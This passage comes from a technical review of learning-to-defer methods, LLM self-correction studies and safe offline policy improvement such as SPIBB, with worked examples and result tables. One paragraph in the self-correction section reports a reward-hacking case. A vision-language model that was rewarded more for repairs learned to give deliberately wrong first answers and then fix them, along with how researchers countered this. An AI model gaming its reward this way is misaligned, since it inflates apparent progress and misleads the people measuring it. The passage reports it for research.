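The problem comes from extending Mozannar and Sontag's loss in the obvious way, with one defer option per expert and one extra term for each expert who is right. Montreuil and colleagues point out that if six of eight experts get an example right, it counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Examples that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on the cases where the choice of who answers matters least. An earlier remedy rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right, but this lowers the other experts' scores, so a specialist needed for a few rare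 cases may never be chosen. In a simulation of that problem, the system picked the specialist in 0% of the cases where it should have.

Their own solution no longer makes the categories and the experts compete for shares. One part of the network estimates the probability of each category, and a separate output for each expert estimates the chance that this expert is right. The gate compares the highest estimate from each group. In the specialist simulation, this system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 largely redundant artificial experts, it was about 92% accurate, and it was the only method to beat the plain classifier (about 91%) at all three sizes. One of the older methods fell from 86.0% to 78.3% as the number of experts grew, so a developer using it would have got better accuracy from the plain classifier alone.

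This design resembles the gate added afterwards that Mozannar and Sontag argued against, since the classifier's outputs no longer adapt to what the experts are good at. The two findings are compatible if adapting helps mainly when the classifier is too weak or has too little data to learn the whole task. When it can learn the whole task, keeping the experts from interfering seems to matter more. Even the new method's gate may not always improve accuracy. On the forest-cover data, the whole system was 93.4% accurate, but its classifier scored 94.1%. If both figures cover the same inputs, as they appear to, deferring made the system slightly less accurate.

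An expert's reliability also depends on the information they get. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study systems that choose an expert and a source of advice for that expert, such as a set of retrieved documents, before seeing the advice. For each expert, the best policy finds the advice option, including no advice, with the lowest combined total of expected errors and fees. It then picks the expert with the lowest total.

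Training one gate for experts and another for advice, then multiplying their losses, can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose expert A has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and expert B has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without advice. With one common type of loss, the product method scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two penalties, which gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The method chooses B because its score is lower, but A's score is higher only because it includes the penalty for using A with advice, which the best choice avoids.

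The alternative method estimates each option's error rate separately for cases where a reference expert is right and cases where that expert is wrong. If an option fails 10% of the time when the expert is right and 60% when the expert is wrong, and the expert is wrong 20% of the time, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. The reference expert's result is known for every training example, so even examples without paid advice improve the estimate. On a fact-checking dataset, the average penalty for errors and fees was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for the standard loss applied to every pair of expert and source. On a fraud dataset, it was 0.253 compared with 0.258. These gains are small, and the stronger argument for the method is that it needs less paid advice during training.

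### Measuring what deferral achieves

Researchers usually report the accuracy of the whole system, which can hide whether deferring helped. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much more accurate the expert was on the deferred cases than the model would have been. If a developer can run the model on those cases too, they can subtract its accuracy from the expert's. Multiplying the difference by the share of cases deferred gives the change in overall accuracy. For example, if the expert is 10 percentage points more accurate than the model on the 20% of cases deferred, overall accuracy rises by 2 points.

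When the model's predictions on deferred cases are unavailable, for example because its owner won't share them with an outside auditor, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method from economics. Most gates give each case a score and defer it if the score passes a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, except that the expert handles those above it and the model handles the rest. A jump in accuracy at the threshold therefore estimates the effect of deferring such borderline cases. If the expert is clearly better on them, the gate should defer more often, and if the model is better, it should defer less often. If deferring carries no penalty, the jump is zero at the best threshold, where *p* equals *q*.

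The method covers only borderline cases, and it needs a lot of them. In tests on four real datasets, most of the estimated jumps were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method also assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. This assumption could fail if, for example, the display changes color at the threshold and experts take more care over cases with a high score.

Direct subtraction gave clearer results. On galaxy photographs, the model was more accurate overall than the human labels, and deferring lowered accuracy unless the gate was very selective. When the gate deferred only the hardest 10% of images, people were an estimated 9.6 points more accurate than the model on those images. That adds about 1 point to overall accuracy, and the gain could easily be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made.

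On chest X-rays, deferring about 20% of cases raised accuracy on those cases by 21 points. The gain was 26 points for male patients, but it was smaller for female patients and may have been zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped men but not women, which goes too far because the data don't rule out a gain for women. Still, a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to check whether the benefit differed by sex.

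## When should a revised answer replace the first one?

The first answer is the default, and a revised answer should replace it if revising is more likely to fix a mistake than to spoil a correct answer. Revising becomes riskier as first answers get better, because there are more correct answers to spoil and fewer mistakes to fix.

When a model reconsiders its answers, it can correct wrong ones and spoil right ones. As with the copy-editor, the change in accuracy is the share of all answers corrected minus the share spoiled, or (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*. Here *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* is the fraction of wrong answers corrected, and *h* is the fraction of right answers spoiled.

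Suppose 90% of first answers are right and revision spoils 5% of those, or 4.5% of all answers. Only 10% of first answers were wrong, so revision raises accuracy only if it repairs more than 45% of the errors. If 95% of first answers are right, it has to repair more than 95% of the errors. With a harm weight of 2, where each spoiled answer counts as much as two repaired ones, the threshold in the first case rises from 45% to 90%.

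### Results from 29 models

Zhang measured these rates for 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered questions from three tests and then reconsidered their answers without new evidence. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and Corr2Cause has questions about whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. The table shows how many combinations of model and test had a change in accuracy when the revised answer was always used.

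| Test | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| Corr2Cause | 14 | 9 | 3 |

Many changes were tiny, but some were large. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, and Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. A score that far below chance on yes-or-no questions suggests that many revised answers were in the wrong format and so counted as errors. On Corr2Cause, three models scored exactly 84.77% on their first answers, probably because each gave the same answer to every question. If so, Qwen3-Coder-30B's revised answers were still slightly less accurate than answering "no" every time.

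The largest gain on GSM8K was Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5 percentage points, which came despite the 19.1% conditional harm rate mentioned earlier:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

Only 17.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers were right, whereas *S²R* (2025), a paper on training models to check their own work, reports 84.4% for the same model on the same test. For Llama-3.1-70B, the two figures are 35.5% and 94.1%. Zhang's setup probably lowered the accuracy of the first answers (at least one of the GSM8K runs limited answers to 256 tokens), so revision partly made up for a poor first attempt. If Llama-3.1-8B had started at 84.4%, and revision had corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen by about 11 points. Those rates would probably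 change too, but the 25.5-point gain is weak evidence of how revision would work with a better first prompt.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already found this problem in earlier research. On a test of writing under constraints, revision raised a model's score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the revision prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. With the better explanation in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

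The wording of the request to reconsider also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions and five different instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, but a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Pushing models to switch spoiled more additional answers than it corrected.

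A score can also stay the same because revision had no effect. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K before and after revision, without correcting or spoiling any. The test program kept the first answer unless the model used the required format to explicitly request a change, so in effect it always fell back to the first answer.

### Keep, revise or gate?

A developer can train a gate to decide, for each question, whether to keep the first answer or revise it. Zhang's gates used only signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. This kind of gate saves computation because the model doesn't generate a revision when the gate keeps the first answer. A gate that compares both answers has more information, but it saves no computation because the model must always generate the revision first.

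A gate that chooses between the first and revised answers is worth having only if it beats both always keeping the first answer and always revising. On GSM8K, a gate raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 17.4% to 43.6%, but this was only 0.6 points better than always revising, which gave 43.0%. On BoolQ, the gate for Qwen2.5-7B reached 86.0%, which was 5.2 points better than keeping every first answer (80.8%) and well above always revising (72.3%).

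The gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Some failed by rejecting good revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B's gate, for example, stayed at 56.1% on Corr2Cause and missed the entire gain from revising. A gate can easily make this mistake if it selects answers that are likely to be wrong, because an uncertain answer may still be wrong after a second attempt. The gate needs to predict which answers the revision will fix.

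Even when Zhang chose one of the three policies for each model and test, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations.

All of these comparisons give repairs and spoiled answers equal weight, but a gate can be more valuable when spoiled answers count for more. Llama-3.1-8B's gate let through 369 of the 381 repairs and 24 of the 44 spoiled answers, assuming both sets of counts cover the same questions. If a spoiled answer counts as much as a repair (*w* = 1), the gate's net gain is 345 answers, against 337 for always revising. If a spoiled answer counts five times as much (*w* = 5), the gate's weighted net gain is 249, against 161 for always revising.

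The gate results are exploratory, as Zhang says. The surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions not used to build it, and a gate tested on its own training questions will look better than it is. Three results are also inconsistent, because the gates are recorded as revising every answer, yet their accuracy differs from that of always revising. Only two of the 82 combinations have complete records of the answers before and after revision. The counts of where revision helped or hurt are more reliable because they don't depend on the gates, but they cover only open-weight models.

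### Why it matters whether an answer is easy to check

Revision without new evidence can work only if the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is often about as hard as answering the question. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 and four other models answer college-level materials science questions, look for problems in their answers, and revise them. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better, for a net loss of 2.1 points.

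In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a problem that did not exist. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually repeated it. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, perhaps because the models had more right answers to change on the easy questions. Letting the models write and run code worked better, raising accuracy for four of the five.

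*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes some tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In one task, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a long formula holds, and a solution can be checked clause by clause. Revision helped all five models on this task, raising Mistral Large's score from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Mistral Large changed about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the other models changed less than 1% of theirs. Some of the gain may come from the prompts, since only the revision prompt instructed the model to check each clause in turn.

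Across 23 kinds of reasoning problem, revision tended to help more on those that two other language models had rated as easier to check or as needing more reasoning. It raised scores by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

On harder questions, a small gain in accuracy can hide many correct answers that revision made wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 22 of 200 expert-level multiple-choice questions correctly. Revision made 17 of those 22 answers wrong and corrected 22 others, so accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. The rise is not statistically significant, and the pattern looks much like guessing again. Replacing first answers does almost no harm when they are little better than guesses.

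A high revision rate is not a reliable sign that revising makes a model's answers worse. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues and scored worse, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% and scored better.

### What training has changed

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 became less accurate when it revised its answers without outside feedback. On a sample of GSM8K questions, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, which prevented the model from changing correct answers.

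In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on wrong answers followed by right ones mostly taught it to leave its answers alone. When they added examples in which both answers were right, the model neither corrected its wrong answers nor spoiled its right ones. Fine-tuning also prepares a model for the mistakes in its training examples, which may differ from the ones it later makes itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on artificial errors often noticed a mistake of their own and then repeated it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models often recover from errors that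 researchers plant in their reasoning, but this is limited evidence that they can correct their own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning lets a model practice on its own mistakes, but rewarding only right answers doesn't teach it to revise, because it can get the same reward by improving its first answer and never changing it. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. The first stage rewarded the second answer while keeping the first answer close to the original model's. The second stage rewarded both answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and an equal penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows the results on a set of competition mathematics problems.

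| Share of all problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Revised answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Right answer spoiled | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong answer repaired | 4.6% | 5.8% |

Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Nearly all of that improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of right first answers that revision made wrong fell from 30% to about 2%. In programming, where the trained model was Gemini 1.0 Pro, fixing wrong answers mattered more. The share of problems where revision fixed a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share where it spoiled a right one fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

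Revision also has to do better than other uses of the same computing power, such as generating several answers and taking the most common one. Kumar and colleagues found that taking the most common of 32 separate answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 and revising each once raised it by 10.5.

Rewarding a model for repairing its answers can backfire, because the model also controls the first answer, which is the default. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that received a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.75 for keeping a right one. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, give a wrong first answer anyway, and then fix it, which would have looked like progress if measured by the number of repairs.

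The researchers solved this by treating the first answer as fixed at the start of training, so that the reward could affect only the revision. Later they also trained on the first answer, but only when both answers were right or both were wrong. Corrections of wrong first answers were also too rare to learn from, occurring in at most 0.3% of cases even when the researchers inserted a word such as "Wait" to prompt a second look. So they created more examples by pairing wrong first answers with right second answers to the same question. The resulting model averaged 71.7% on seven tests, compared with 70.7% for the best model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

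Other methods reward more than the final answer. One version of the method in *S²R* rewards each correct attempt and each check that judges an attempt correctly, though rewarding only the final answer generally worked better. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains the model to prefer fixing a wrong step over continuing from it.

Models trained to reason at length before answering often reconsider an answer without being asked, but they seldom change it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight such models on mathematics problems. Over 90% of the reconsiderations confirmed the existing answer, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48% of the output and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

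Training on examples with more reconsideration still helped, mainly by improving first answers. Kang and colleagues compared models trained on reasoning that stopped at the first answer with models trained on reasoning that continued to the sixth. The second group's first answers were 3.75 points more accurate, while the benefit from reconsidering grew by only 0.3 points.

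## How can a new policy be kept from doing worse than the one it replaces?

The most reliable way is to change the old policy only where the records contain enough evidence for a change. In simulations, this usually produces a policy at least as good as the old one. Methods that do this also have mathematical guarantees, but except in very simple problems, the guarantees require far more data than anyone is likely to have.

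Researchers call the problem safe policy improvement. The learner has records of what the baseline policy did and how it turned out, and it can't experiment. It has to produce a new policy for which

P(*V*(new policy) ≥ *V*(baseline policy) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here *V* is a policy's value, its expected total reward. The slack ζ (zeta) is the largest shortfall the user will accept, and δ (delta) is the accepted chance of a larger one. Suppose the telephone help line from the first section solves 50% of callers' problems. With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the learning method must produce a policy that solves at least 48% for at least 95% of the sets of records it might have received. Because *V* is an average, this requirement doesn't limit how many individual callers end up worse off. Limiting that number requires a cap on the harm rate, as described earlier.

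### Why ordinary offline learning fails

Offline learning means learning from records alone. The simplest method estimates how well each action works and always takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the help line has three options when a caller's answer is unclear, and the records contain 42 such calls.

| Action | How often the baseline takes it | Recorded calls | Problems solved | Share solved |
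|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat the question | 60% | 24 | 12 | 0.5 |
| B: transfer the caller | 10% | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| C: read out a menu | 30% | 15 | 9 | 0.6 |

A greedy learner would always choose B, based on only three calls. If B solves only 40% of problems, it has a 6.4% chance of succeeding three times in a row. That is unlikely in any one situation, but a policy covers many. If 25 situations each have a rarely used action like B, there is an 81% chance that at least one of these actions has a perfect record by luck, and the greedy learner will choose it.

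Overrated actions do more harm in problems with several steps, because the learner may steer toward a situation just to use one there. Laroche and colleagues showed this in a small simulated grid, where a program has to reach the opposite corner and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. They trained a new policy on each of 100,000 sets of records generated by a mediocre baseline policy. Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a very large set of records.

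More data didn't steadily help, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained only one or two examples of them. When the researchers instead collected data with a policy that chose actions at random, and so tried each about equally often, ordinary learning became safe after 100 recorded runs. This supports the idea that rarely tried actions caused the failures.

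### Testing the new policy on old records

One remedy is to test the new policy before using it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a way to do this without running the policy:

1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a promising new policy.
3. Use the other part to estimate the new policy's value, and calculate a lower bound that the true value exceeds with probability 1 − δ.
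4. Adopt the new policy if the lower bound is at least as high as the baseline's performance. Otherwise, keep the baseline.

The estimate uses importance sampling, which gives a record more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to act that way. Suppose the 42 calls are the test part and the candidate policy always chooses B. The baseline chose B only 10% of the time, so each B call gets a weight of 10 and the other calls get 0. Three B calls were solved, so the estimated value is 3 × 10 / 42, or 0.71. But with so few calls behind the estimate, a standard 95% lower bound is about 0.04. The baseline solved 24 of the 42 problems, or 0.57, which is above that bound, so the help line keeps the baseline.

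This approach needs no model of how the environment works, so it can handle an unlimited number of situations. But the weights multiply over successive steps. If a new policy is three times as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, that record gets a weight of 59,049, and the result can depend mostly on a few records. The data needed can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps.

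The lower bound is also hard to get right. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, point out that some versions of the method use bounds that are too cautious, while others wrongly assume a normal distribution for small samples or tend to be too optimistic. And the test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so one bad change can get a policy rejected even if its other changes are good.

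### Comparing policies in every plausible environment

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) starts from the set of all environments that are plausible given the records. For each candidate policy, it finds the plausible environment in which the policy compares worst with the baseline. It then chooses the policy whose worst comparison is best:

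maximize over policies π: the minimum over environments *M* of [*V*(π, *M*) − *V*(baseline, *M*)].

The baseline scores zero on this measure, so the chosen policy never scores below zero. It is therefore at least as good as the baseline in the real environment, if that environment is in the plausible set.

In the help-line example, suppose we know that A solves 50% of problems and C solves 60%, but B could solve anywhere from 30% to 100%. The best policy by this measure leaves B at 10% and gives the rest to C. It raises the share of problems solved by 6 percentage points over the baseline, whatever B's true success rate is. Using B more often would shrink that gain if B turned out to be bad, and using it less often would shrink it if B turned out to be good.

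The formula compares both policies in the same environment, which matters. An older approach ignores the baseline and maximizes only the new policy's worst-case value. In the grid experiment, this produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where there were many records, and never went to the goal.

Minimizing robust baseline regret is NP-hard, so large problems probably can't be solved exactly in an efficient way. Petrik and colleagues offered an approximate method, but Laroche and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it assumes the records are accurate about the baseline's own actions, is slow, and relies on a safety check that failed every time in their experiments.

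### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, is the method by Laroche and colleagues that the first section introduced. It reaches the same answer in the help-line example by simple counting. In the language of reinforcement learning, each situation is a state. The user sets a threshold *N*, and the method goes through these steps:

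1. Count how often each action appears in each state. Call an action rare in a state if it appears there fewer than *N* times.
2. Build a model of the environment from the average rewards and the observed frequencies of what happened next.
3. Start with the baseline as the current policy.
4. Use the model to estimate each action's value in each state, assuming that the current policy makes all later decisions.
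5. Update the policy in each state. Rare actions keep the baseline's probabilities, and all the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among the others.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

With a threshold of 10, B counts as rare, so it stays at 10%. C has a better record than A, so C gets the other 90%. The table shows what happens if the estimates for A and C are correct but B's true success rate is very low or very high.

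| Policy | A | B | C | Value if B solves 20% | Value if B solves 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Greedy learner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| SPIBB | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.64 |

SPIBB gains 0.06 in both cases because the new policy uses B as often as the old one, so any error in B's estimated value cancels out. But SPIBB misses a large gain if B really is excellent.

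Keeping rare actions at their old probabilities can also preserve bad actions. If B had failed on all three calls, SPIBB would still use it 10% of the time. Laroche and colleagues therefore tested a variant in which the new policy can use a rare action less often than the baseline but never more often. The variant was safer than the original in most of their experiments, but their proof of safety doesn't cover it.

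### An error budget in place of a threshold

A fixed threshold treats nine observations and ten very differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget for each state. In their version, Soft-SPIBB, any action's probability can change, but a change costs more if there are few records of the action:

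Σ *e*(action) × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε.

The error *e* is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records. If we set *e* to 1/√*n* for simplicity, it is 0.20 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.26 for C. Each unit of probability moved from A to B uses 0.78 units of the budget ε (epsilon), compared with 0.46 for a move from A to C. But B's estimated advantage is five times C's, so the whole budget goes to B. With a budget of 0.1, B's probability rises from 10% to about 23%.

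So the soft version still tries an action whose good results may be luck, but it limits how much it risks. If B's true success rate were 20%, the share of problems the help line solves would fall by about 4 percentage points under the soft version and by 30 under the greedy learner.

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both require the baseline's probabilities, which are often unknown, for instance when the records show what doctors prescribed but not how they decided. Simão and colleagues estimate these probabilities from how often each action appears, which would give B 3/42, or 7%, in the example. Using an estimate adds an error term to the guarantee. This term shrinks only as the number of recorded runs grows, and no choice of threshold can remove it. Without the term, they note, one could take an empty set of records, pretend that a perfect policy had produced it, and expect to do at least as well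 as that policy.

### How well this works in simulations

Simão and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated helicopter that must fly to one corner of an area without going too fast. Scores run from −1 to 10, and the baseline averages 2.27. Positions rarely repeat exactly, so the methods count similar positions as partial matches. Each method learned from 1,000 different sets of records. In the table, "bad run" means the score that 99% of a method's policies exceeded.

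| Method | Beat the baseline (10,000 records) | Average | Bad run | Beat the baseline (3,000 records) | Average | Bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep learning (Double-DQN) | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| Penalty for rare actions (RaMDP) | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| SPIBB | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 100.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 |
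| SPIBB, baseline estimated | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 | 58.2% | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Soft-SPIBB, baseline estimated | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 | 76.0% | 2.48 | 1.71 |

With 10,000 records, RaMDP's average is close to SPIBB's, but its bad runs are far below the baseline, which the averages alone would not show. The estimated baselines in the last two rows come from a neural network trained to imitate the recorded actions. With 3,000 records, this network averaged only 1.47 when flown by itself, yet the policies Soft-SPIBB built from it beat the real baseline in three-quarters of cases.

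These results are probably better than a user who has only records and can't experiment could expect, because the researchers chose the thresholds and budgets after trying several values in the simulator. SPIBB's threshold was 3 for the larger sets and 1 for the smaller ones. RaMDP depends more on this tuning. In the grid experiment, it worked well with a penalty of 0.003, but behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002 and ignored the goal at 0.004.

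How much SPIBB helps also depends on how good the baseline is. Laroche and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems. When the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random, ordinary learning and RaMDP did better than SPIBB on small sets of records. They were also safe, because almost any policy improved on the baseline. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

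### Why the guarantee needs so much data

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

ζ = (4*V*ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)) × √(2*L* / *N*) − *G*, where *L* = log(2 × *S* × *A* × 2^*S* / δ).

*V*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible total reward, *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions, and *G* is the improvement that the learner's model predicts. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If γ is 0.95, a reward that arrives one step later is worth 95% as much.

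The grid has 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, one of the values used in the experiments, the first term is about 128. No policy could fall short by more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every action that SPIBB can change.

There are several reasons for this. *N* is under a square root, so halving the slack takes four times as much data. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here, allows for errors that build up over many steps, and it multiplies the data requirement by its square, 400. The proof also has to cover the case where every estimate is wrong in the most damaging way at once. Soft-SPIBB's most general guarantee is looser still in problems with many steps, although the method did better in the experiments.

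A low threshold doesn't provide high confidence even in the one-step example. C solved 9 of 15 problems and A solved 12 of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test by Thomas and colleagues would reject SPIBB's own policy, because the policy's lower bound is about 0.39, well below the baseline's 0.57. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 protects against the worst flukes, but the evidence that it works comes from simulations, not the theorem.

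### Getting more from the same records

Using what is already known about the environment can reduce the data needed. If the chance of slipping on an icy grid is the same everywhere, for example, three observations of each of 20 moves provide 60 observations of one slip rate. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, let SPIBB pool its counts this way when the user specifies which probabilities are the same. In a grid problem and a game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling reduced the data needed more than a hundredfold.

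The learner can also rule out an action before looking at any records if the action's best possible result is worse than what another action guarantees. This saved about as much data in two other games, one of them based on Pac-Man, but had no effect in the remaining three test problems. A more thorough version of the check took six hours to examine a single action in a single state, so it isn't practical yet.

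With pooling, one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the problems, some of the new policies did worse than the baseline, and the drops were larger with pooling than without. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed these drops in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues note that every drop stayed within the slack allowed by the guarantee, but that slack was very large, about 41 for the 20-round game at the lower threshold. If each round is worth one point either way, no policy could fall that far below the baseline.

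Another approach avoids counting states altogether. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study one-off decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, and let the policy abstain when the records don't settle the matter. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the records in half. On the first half, find the policy with the best estimated result among a fixed set of simple rules.
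2. Collect all the other rules that do nearly as well, so that the data can't clearly tell them apart.
3. Turn each of these into a rule that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. On the second half, choose the abstaining rule with the best result. Abstaining earns the average of the two options' outcomes plus a small bonus, *p*.

Suppose the best rule is to treat everyone over 60, but a rule that treats everyone over 65 does almost as well. The two rules disagree only about people between 60 and 65, so the method may abstain for that group and decide for everyone else.

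The bonus for abstaining makes learning much faster. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall, compared with the best rule that always decides, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records. A learner that must always decide can generally expect only 1/√*n*. With a hundred times as much data, the shortfall is about a hundred times smaller for the policy that can abstain and about ten times smaller for the learner that can't. Abstaining helps because near-ties take the most data to resolve, and the policy can leave them unresolved. If the bonus is zero and a coin flip decides the abstained cases, the rate goes back to 1/√*n*, which is no worse than for a learner that always decides.

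This method falls back for particular kinds of people, whereas the test by Thomas and colleagues accepts or rejects the whole policy. It falls back where good rules disagree, so unlike SPIBB, it doesn't need repeated observations of the same state. But the faster rate depends on the bonus, which amounts to an assumption about the fallback. When an existing policy handles the abstained cases, the result holds only if that policy beats a coin flip on them by at least *p*. Like conformal policy learning, the method also needs records in which similar people got different options.

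### When the baseline is unsafe

SPIBB assumes that the baseline is an acceptable fallback. If an old help-line policy hangs up on 10% of callers in some unusual situation, a new policy trained with SPIBB will keep doing so. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) address this in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* by adding a shield, which filters out dangerous actions.

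The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and the transitions that are possible. The method then uses the records to work out a range for each transition's probability. For every action, it calculates the worst-case chance of failing to reach a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. If this chance is above a limit, such as 20%, the shield blocks the action, for the baseline as well as the new policy. The baseline's probability for blocked actions is divided equally among the allowed ones, and SPIBB then runs as usual. (Here the shield restricts what the policy can learn. A later section covers checks that take control from a system while it is running.)

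Galesloot and colleagues tested this on four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs for each. Shielding helped most when data was scarce, and with plenty of data, shielded and unshielded runs performed about equally well. The exception was the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run regardless of the amount of data.

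The baselines in these tests mixed a sensible policy with random actions, usually half and half, so the shield had many bad actions to remove. A carefully designed baseline would probably have fewer. The guarantee fails in states where no action meets the limit, and the method then allows the least dangerous actions instead.

### Learning while the policy is in use

If the learner can experiment, it can find out whether B works by trying it, but it must avoid losing too much along the way. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case, a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among the same few actions and sees only the reward of the one it chose. At every point, the learner's total expected reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default action would have earned by then.

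The learner first picks the action that would be best if every uncertain estimate were as high as is plausible. It takes that action only if the total would stay above the required minimum even with the lowest plausible values. Otherwise, it takes the default.

Suppose the default solves 50% of problems and α is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 45%. Each use of the default puts 0.05 in reserve. An untried action might never work, and trying it once could leave the learner 0.45 short of the requirement. The learner therefore uses the default nine times before it tries anything new. Once it has enough evidence that an action solves at least 45% of problems, it can use that action without needing the reserve. A smaller α gives more protection but slows down learning.

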